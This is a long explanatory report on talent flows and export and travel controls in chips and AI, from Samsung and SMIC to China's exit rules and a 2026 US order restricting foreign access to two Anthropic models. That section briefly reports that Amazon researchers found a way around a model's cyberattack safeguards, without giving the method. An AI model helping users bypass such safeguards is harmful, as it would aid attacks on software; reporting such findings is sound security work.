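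But the resemblance began too early for Liang to explain all of it. Samsung was making 45 nm processors for the first iPad by early 2010, months after Liang arrived in Korea, and developing a process takes years. Samsung could also study TSMC's chips under a microscope, just as TSMC's experts studied Samsung's. Five former colleagues moved with Liang, and Samsung already had money, the foundation from IBM and a large research staff. ExtremeTech (2015) argued that no individual can keep a modern chip process advancing alone for long, because the work takes enormous capital and hundreds of engineers.

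Samsung's lead was also short. Analysts had expected TSMC to lose 80 percent of Apple's new orders, but TSMC shared production of that generation of iPhone processors with Samsung and made all of the next one. Liang probably helped Samsung choose the right methods sooner and avoid some failed experiments, which may have saved it a year or so at a critical moment.

### Liang's second move, to SMIC

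In late 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Three years later he wrote a letter threatening to resign, angry that the board had hired a former superior from TSMC without consulting him. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* translated the letter. In it, Liang claimed that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of chip process, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that an average company would have needed more than ten.

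Liang was defending himself, and his count is generous because SMIC's 12 nm process was a refinement of its 14 nm one. But his main claim held up. In December 2020, analysts quoted in Caixin Global's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) thought that SMIC, newly under American restrictions, would almost certainly retreat to older technology. Instead, it was shipping 7 nm chips by about mid-2022, according to Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026). Liang had withdrawn his resignation and stayed as joint chief executive, though Verdict reports that he gave up his board seat in 2021.

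| Process | Where it appeared | Comparison with TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's first 7 nm version (N+1) | Shipping by about mid-2022 | TSMC began volume production of 7 nm in 2018 |
| Second version (N+2) | Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip, 2023 | Reportedly a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process |
| Third version (N+3) | Huawei's Kirin 9030, late 2025 | As dense as TSMC's 6 nm process, which dates from 2020 |

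SMIC had employed engineers from TSMC long before Liang joined. Its founder, Richard Chang, brought over a team in 2000, and TSMC later successfully sued SMIC for taking its technology. SMIC was still many years behind TSMC in 2017, so experienced staff had not been enough. Its rapid progress after Liang arrived suggests that a leader who had already worked on Samsung's move to 14 nm made a real difference. Fortune (2021) described the boardroom dispute as a sign of how much mainland chipmakers still depended on engineers from Taiwan.

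SMIC was also getting a great deal of money from the Chinese state and could still buy most foreign machines. If its later 7 nm process was a close copy of TSMC's, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports, its engineers could have learned much of it by taking TSMC's chips apart. They would still have needed to work out how to make each layer, which the finished chip does not show.

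SMIC's progress slowed after 2022. The company took more than three years to go from its first 7 nm chips to the third version, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes as an extension of the same 7 nm family. Heise online quotes TechInsights' finding that the new process is still considerably less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC has no access to the latest printing machines, so it has to expose each fine layer several times with older ones, which takes longer and allows more errors. One detail of the new process is finer than in Intel's latest chips, but Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* explains that this does not make it competitive overall. An expert like Liang can help a company get more from its existing machines but cannot easily make up for the lack of newer ones.

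No such American rule existed when Liang joined SMIC, and the current one would not apply to an engineer who is neither an American citizen nor a resident. TSMC still relies on the courts. In November 2025 it sued Lo Wei-jen, who had received one of the two research posts created in 2006, over his move to Intel (Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025)).

### Former ASML engineers and China's lithography machine

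SMIC lacks the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. ASML, the only company that sells them, charges about $250 million each and says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines.

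Since 2019 China had been offering experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The price of one EUV machine would cover at least 350 such bonuses. The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who knew sensitive details but no longer had an employer to restrain them. They worked under false names and had matching identity cards. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, was a prominent recruit to China's wider EUV effort. Lin's group at a Shanghai institute applied for eight patents in 18 months.

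EUV light is hard to produce. A laser hits drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the plasma's light. The Chinese prototype could generate this light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. It was also many times larger than ASML's machine, which is the size of a school bus, because the team had failed to make it as compact. Its greatest weakness was the optics, for which ASML relies on the German company Zeiss.

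The recruits Reuters describes came from ASML, and the prototype's strengths and weaknesses roughly match their experience. They made fast progress with the light source, but the mirrors depend on skills at Zeiss, and a Chinese institute in Changchun had to develop a substitute. Insiders could bring only part of the know-how, as with the early copies of the atomic bomb.

Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The sources were anonymous and close to the project, so they may have overstated its success, and nobody outside the project has examined the machine. The sources also described other help. The laboratory took parts from older ASML machines and bought more parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them, each with a camera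 filming their desk. The Changchun institute had studied EUV optics for many years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, said that China also had the advantage of knowing that a commercial machine was possible.

The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its machines were not used to make commercial chips until 2019. If China meets either date, it will have gone from a prototype to working chips far faster than ASML did, though making a few working chips is still far short of reliable mass production. Analysts had expected China to need about a decade to match the West, so the engineers may have saved it several years. The date of the first working chips will be much better evidence of this than the prototype is.

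The US-person rule could do little about this team. It does not cover an engineer who worked at ASML in the Netherlands and never acquired American citizenship or residence. Some recruits who had become citizens of other countries reportedly received Chinese passports and were allowed to keep both nationalities. Any who kept American citizenship would still be US persons, but a false name makes a violation hard to discover. ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, and European privacy law limits how far it can track them. Its confidentiality agreements are also hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won $845 million in a trade-secrets case against a former engineer, who filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with state support.

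### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 members of both parties in the House of Representatives proposed similar powers for AI. Their Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, or ENFORCE Act, would have let the Commerce Department require licences for exporting AI systems that threatened national security. It would also have allowed "U.S. persons controls". American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* gives the example of making American laboratories carry out security checks before working with Chinese ones linked to the military. Officials had restricted Americans' work on chips by tying it to weapons or military intelligence, and the act would have removed the need to do so for AI.

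American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, objected that the definition of a covered system was too broad. It covered systems that someone could foreseeably modify to perform dangerous tasks, which might include the face recognition used in airports and shops. Universities would have needed licences for many of their foreign students, and slow approvals could have delayed early research. Supporters could answer that the bill only allowed officials to write rules, and that those rules could have been narrow. But researchers deciding whether to take a job or start a collaboration would have had to guess what the rules would be.

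The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority that month. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without either chamber voting on it. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) notes that American controls had until then dealt mostly with hardware, and that the few on AI software were narrow. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department was willing to restrict AI models without the new law, but the order limited foreigners' access, not Americans' choice of employer.

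The closest thing to a US-person rule for AI is the Bureau's May 2025 warning that Americans may need a licence to help train a model for a Chinese company if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Bureau had dropped this knowledge requirement for advanced chips in 2022, on the grounds that Americans could seldom tell what the chips were for. It is no easier to tell what a general-purpose AI model will be used for, because a company can offer the same model to the public and to the army.

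## China's limits on travel by its AI staff

China began restricting travel by its AI experts while the United States was restricting the work Americans could do for Chinese technology companies. According to press reports, Chinese officials advised the experts in early 2025 to avoid the United States, and by May 2026 some needed approval before any trip abroad. Almost everything known about this approval system comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Separately, the Chinese government has published a rule that allows exit bans on people who break its technology-export laws.

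| First reported or published | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States and its allies | Unnamed people |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek stops some research staff from travelling freely | Three unnamed people |
| March 2026 | Exit ban on two founders of the start-up Manus | Two or three unnamed people |
| May 2026 | Prior approval for trips by top AI staff at private companies | Unnamed people |
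| 31 July 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules, in force from 15 September | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Prior approval for trips by some relatives | Unnamed people |
| 16 October 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |

### From advice to approval

China has long limited private travel by senior officials and by executives of state companies who see confidential information (The Express Tribune, *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect*, 2026). Wu (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, adds nuclear scientists and key university researchers to the list, and notes that these older limits sometimes covered families. But a considerable share of China's elite AI specialists have emerged since the release of ChatGPT, mainly in large technology companies or private start-ups, according to a Bloomberg report of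 28 September 2026 quoted by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Limits designed for state employees therefore missed many of the people who train China's leading models.

On 28 February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported China's first known attempt to limit travel by its AI staff. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) summarises the report. Officials were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was essential. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that there was no outright ban, and that officials gave the instructions in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where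 Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. The founder of one large AI start-up had already cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, so the advice evidently began before the Journal's report.

The limits at DeepSeek became public in March 2025. In The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, three people familiar with the company said its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people said the Zhejiang government screened investors before letting them meet the company's leaders.

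Later reports said that DeepSeek's staff had to surrender their passports, but they disagree about who gave the order. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first attributes it to the Chinese government and then to DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves the question open. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, so the order cannot have affected many people.

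The reports also give different dates for the start of the controls. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that the controls at DeepSeek began "earlier this year", in March, shortly after the release of the R1 model. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the other accounts date from March 2025, so The Next Web's date is almost certainly a year too late. It may have confused DeepSeek's own controls with wider government controls, which Bloomberg dates to the beginning of 2026.

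Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun to require approval for overseas travel by people who did advanced AI work and whom they considered strategically important. The companies affected included Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) says the limits covered founders, researchers and executives, but that it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role. The Next Web writes that several thousand researchers could eventually come under the controls, but gives no source for the number.

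On 28 September Bloomberg reported that China had extended the approval system to the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking, who now needed permission to go abroad even for a short trip. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about this and that Beijing planned to add more people over time. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, stresses that in Bloomberg's account the measure was not a complete ban on travel, and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every restricted person's family.

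The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg reported similar measures over 19 months, so the story is unlikely to be entirely wrong. But nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval, how long it takes or how often officials refuse. The system may mainly be a way to track trips, if officials nearly always approve them, or it may amount to an exit ban with no published law or way to appeal, if they usually refuse.

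### What Order No. 841 allows

The published rule is part of a regulation by the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), Premier Li Qiang signed the decree, which became public on 31 July and took effect on 15 September. Most of the regulation's 19 articles cover topics like safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and the agencies that help people with their paperwork.

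One sentence of Article 4 concerns technology. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it covers a Chinese citizen who violates "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Officials must find a violation, but they don't have to show that it caused harm. The phrase "or other regulations" gives them some choice over which laws count. The Ministry of Commerce or another relevant department of the central government decides whether to impose a ban, and Article 4 does not require court approval. Immigration officers enforce the decision at the border.

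The sentence on technology sets no minimum or maximum length for an exit ban, so a ban could continue indefinitely. Article 4 also allows bans of six months to three years on people whom the police have detained for illegal border crossings or document fraud, and on people who break the law abroad in ways that endanger national security.

Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to challenge it. The department may withhold the notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. Officials could argue that almost any ban over sensitive technology affects national security, so the exception may well cover most of the people who would need the notice.

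The order does not clearly require the department to tell a person about a ban before it begins. The department must inform the immigration authorities promptly, but Article 6 sets no explicit deadline for informing the person, who could first learn of the ban at an airport. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who wrote a guide to the order for the Chinese firm Han Kun, nevertheless read it as requiring advance notice.

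Article 4 gave the government less new power than the headlines suggested. Since 2013 the Exit and Entry Administration Law has let central government departments stop citizens who may endanger national security or interests from leaving the country, even if those citizens have broken no rule. Song and Guan describe the order as building on that clause. The order mainly adds an explicit link between exit bans and export-control law, and a duty to give notice, with large exceptions.

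No use of the technology sentence appears to have become public. When the order took effect, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the grounds for a ban vaguely. He said outsiders would learn how China applied its powers only after there were cases. Because departments can withhold notice, some people may already be banned without knowing it. The rule may also affect behaviour even if it is never used. Dylan Loh, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the restrictions signalled that China would act against leaks.

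### Violations and jobs

Under the approval system that Bloomberg describes, people whose work officials consider strategically important must ask permission before travelling, even if they have committed no violation. Song and Guan interpret Order No. 841 as not authorising this. They write that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the order creates no new system of exit approval.

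Some accounts don't make this difference clear. Wu describes the order as the legal basis for tightening the earlier limits and says it gives officials power over people who may endanger technological security, but doesn't mention that these people must have broken a rule. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government body that handles relations with China, told reporters that the order would "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis. He was especially worried about Taiwanese who work in technology. China replied that the order gave Taiwanese better legal protection. Shen's criticism applies to bans on people who have broken export rules, although the 2013 law already gave officials a basis for many of these bans, but not to the approval system, which still has no published rules of its own.

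Song and Guan also distinguish a formal exit ban from an employer's custody of travel documents, though in a passage about public officials. An employee who keeps a passport that the employer wants back has broken an internal rule, but border officers will stop that person only if a government authority has imposed a ban. The distinction could matter in a dispute, but it offers little practical help to an engineer whose employer already holds the passport.

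The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, has tried to reassure the public that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). For an AI engineer, however, the distinction depends on what counts as exporting technology, which might include a conversation.

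Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether staff could transfer controlled technology abroad through conversation, remote access or a portable device. They recommend checks before departure for core technical staff, with written records and clear limits on what these employees may share. They also want companies to review employees' plans to join a foreign competitor. A cautious company would probably apply such checks to everyone in an important research post, since it could not easily tell who might break the rules. A law aimed at violations could therefore lead employers to restrict people because of their jobs.

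### The draft list of AI technologies

The number of AI staff Article 4 could affect depends on which technologies China controls. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

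The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, which includes much of what DeepSeek and Moonshot have disclosed about their models. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would mainly apply to unpublished methods, many of which engineers know from memory. If the final rules treat technical advice as an export, an engineer could violate them by explaining to a foreign laboratory how to set up a training run, and officials would then have the violation that Article 4 requires.

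ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Failing to register might already count as a violation, but it is unclear how officials would treat an individual employee.

### Manus and its founders

Well before Order No. 841, Beijing could already stop AI founders from leaving China, as the case of Manus shows. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It began in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus and that Manus would close its Chinese operations. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, pointing out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

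In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, both founders of the company, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, although both were based in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* reports that the Financial Times had three sources for the summons and two for the exit ban. The founders could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, which also quotes a statement that the deal with Meta had complied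 fully with the law.

Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving if they might face an investigation. The ban on Xiao and Ji therefore looks more like a way to keep them available to investigators, and perhaps to put pressure on Meta, than part of a general limit on AI staff. It came too late to keep their expertise in China, because they had already moved to Singapore and Meta had announced the purchase about three months earlier.

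In April China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus. By late September Meta was separating the two companies' operations and data systems, according to Newtalk. The separation can return software and control of the business to Manus, but Meta's engineers will still know whatever they learned from Manus. If Beijing's aim was to protect know-how, it had a strong reason to act earlier the next time, before a founder or company left China.

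The sale of Manus probably sped up a policy that Beijing had already begun. The advice against travel to the United States and the measures at DeepSeek came months earlier. InternetUA quotes Bloomberg as reporting that the sale increased officials' fears of losing important technology and talent, but Newtalk cautions that there is no evidence that the sale directly caused the later limits on staff and their families.

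### Leaks, poaching and arrest abroad

Officials have not publicly explained the approval system, so most of what is known about their aims also comes from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal's sources mentioned fears that AI experts would reveal confidential information abroad or that a foreign government would detain them. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* adds that the 2025 advice also reflected concern about American companies recruiting Chinese staff. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, saw Order No. 841 as further evidence that China was serious about stopping the transfer of important technology and technical knowledge.

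Travel limits can prevent only some leaks. An engineer abroad might tell a former classmate about an unreleased model, or lose a laptop full of code to a thief or a border officer. Keeping the engineer in Hangzhou removes those risks, but he or she could still send a file or explain a method on a video call. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on, whether remotely or during a week at a conference, because it usually takes months of working together. Limits on short trips therefore protect particular secrets better than they protect an experienced researcher's judgement.

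Travel limits are better suited to preventing recruitment, and extending them to families fits that aim. Wu reports speculation that officials would justify the extension as protecting relatives' safety, but that the real purpose was to stop whole households from fleeing. Someone whose spouse and children are still in China has a strong reason to return from a business trip. It is less clear how many people would leave if they could. Most leading researchers who earned their first degrees in China already work there, and American visa rules discourage some of those who might leave.

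The fear of arrest has a precedent in the case of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Canada detained her in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and she could not return to China until September 2021. The American charges concerned what she had told a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, so the case doesn't suggest that someone could be arrested just for working on AI. Still, an executive whose company had bought restricted chips might reasonably worry. That risk could justify the 2025 advice, which covered the United States and its allies, but it is a weaker reason to require approval for overseas travel in general, or for a child's holiday in a country that has good relations with Beijing.

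### Evidence of effects

Nobody appears to have measured the travel limits' effect on Chinese AI research. The evidence on conferences consists of a few individual decisions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, but he may have had other reasons. The Next Web expects the limits to complicate international collaboration, which has been a strength of Chinese academic AI research. Publication counts cannot yet show whether this is happening. Researchers submitted papers for NeurIPS 2025 in May of that year, a year before Bloomberg disclosed the approval system, and a paper's author list does not show who travelled to present it. American visa delays also keep Chinese researchers away from conferences, so China's limits would not necessarily be the cause of a future fall in attendance.

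Researchers who are considering a return to China may be the group most sensitive to travel limits, because they would give up the freedom to move between China and the country they live in now, perhaps for their spouses and children as well. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca reports. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, returned without being forced to by any exit control. A future founder with similar options might hesitate, but there are no figures on whether returns have fallen since the limits became known.

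The Next Web reports that Moonshot and several other Chinese AI companies are considering moving their legal registration from overseas back to mainland China. It attributes this to the blocked Manus deal and to signals that companies registered abroad will find it harder to sell shares in China. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies had also told leading AI companies to reject American investment unless they had clearance. These financial pressures are enough to explain the plans without the travel limits. Moving to Singapore has not reliably protected Chinese companies either, and Fortune cites the video app TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein as examples. A founder who wants to avoid Beijing's control may now have to start a company abroad, before it has staff or technology in China.

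Bloomberg's September report suggested that the limits could make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Officials restrict people only once their work has become important, so a graduate who expects to reach that point has a reason to leave first. Soviet scientists, by contrast, needed an exit visa at every stage of their careers. But there is no evidence yet that more young engineers are leaving China. Many may risk losing their freedom to travel in return for a good job at DeepSeek or Alibaba, especially while the United States is making it harder for them to enter.

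## The June 2026 US order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department withdrew it 18 days later. The order drew on the deemed-export rule, which chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have worked under for decades, but the government had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

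### How deemed exports work

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. So a company generally needs a licence to show an employee a chip design if it would need one to send the design to that employee's country. It may need a licence for one engineer but not for a colleague of another nationality who does the same job.

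Under the deemed-export rule, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the process steps for an advanced chip. A release has to reveal that information. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs.

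Each licence application covers one named person and includes a CV, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will reach someone who shouldn't have it, according to Just Security. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides, and the approval may require safeguards such as those in a technology control plan. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review export licence applications. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

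Companies have to consider all this before a foreign employee starts work. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, notes that an employer filing an H-1B petition must state whether the job requires an export licence. Civil fines can reach about $374,000 or more per violation, and a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

Published information is exempt, so an American laboratory can discuss a paper or a piece of code with all its staff if anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely. The exemption does not cover unpublished training methods, and it may not cover what a model writes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a reply to one user is not a publication, even if the model is open to the public. It reports that models from four leading American developers all produced information in tests that would probably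 count as controlled military data. A foreign employee who tests an unreleased model could therefore receive a deemed export by accident, even if the government does not control the model itself.

Earlier controls on emerging technologies mostly left out deemed exports. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted them because it worried about the effect on US business. New technologies often come from companies with many foreign staff, so requiring a licence for each foreign employee could slow work in the United States before it slowed anyone abroad.

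### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found and reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

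Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says the letter applied to any foreign person "wherever located" and explicitly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

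The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV, citing The New York Times, reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to remove the models. It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

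### The government's concern and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote in his letter that there was a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. Broadly, officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software weaknesses. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

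These concerns are all about what outside users might do with the models. They do not explain why Anthropic's foreign researchers would be a danger, and no separate reason for including them has become public. The order may have covered the researchers only because it applied to every foreign person.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, foreign hackers who lost this bypass could get most of what it offered elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had reported. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts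 it* points out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way around them could justify government action.

The company also argued that perfect safeguards were probably impossible, so recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop all leading developers from releasing new ones if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position within two days, and the number of signatories later passed 150.

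The two sides give different accounts of what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts could be true, since the approval would have come before Amazon's discovery.

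At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, was asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because an "is informed" letter does not require the review that a licence application does.

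### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows the Bureau to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing such a risk. But it says there was no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person in the world.

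A more basic problem is that export law may not have covered remote use of the models at all. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and receive answers, but never see the source code or model weights. The Bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

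The government could reply that answers can give away a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because the rule exempts object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, work out source code from it. Rozenshtein makes a better argument for the government, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop cyberattack tools already subject to export controls. But this argument would cover only those answers, and the order covered all use of the models.

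The case for controlling model weights is much stronger, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration put weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule a few months later. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would affect foreign employees who work with the weights. The government therefore has a firmer legal basis for restricting some of a laboratory's foreign researchers than for restricting its foreign customers, although its stated concern in June was about people outside the company.

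Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, so courts may never settle the question in this case.

### How the order ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls on Fable 5 remained in place. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

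Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department cited the company's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on releasing current and future models. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of compute. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

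None of the published terms limits what foreign employees may do or requires Anthropic to check them more closely. Officials would probably have asked for such limits or checks if they had seen the company's foreign staff as a serious danger. Instead, they let those employees use the models again four days before foreign customers could.

### The earlier proposal to bar foreign staff

Administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, according to Just Security's summary of a report by The Information. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June. The report, *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, appeared after the letter to Anthropic had revived fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent.

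OpenAI was among the companies that objected to such limits. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also drawing on The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff the weekend after the order. He said the company had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere in the world.

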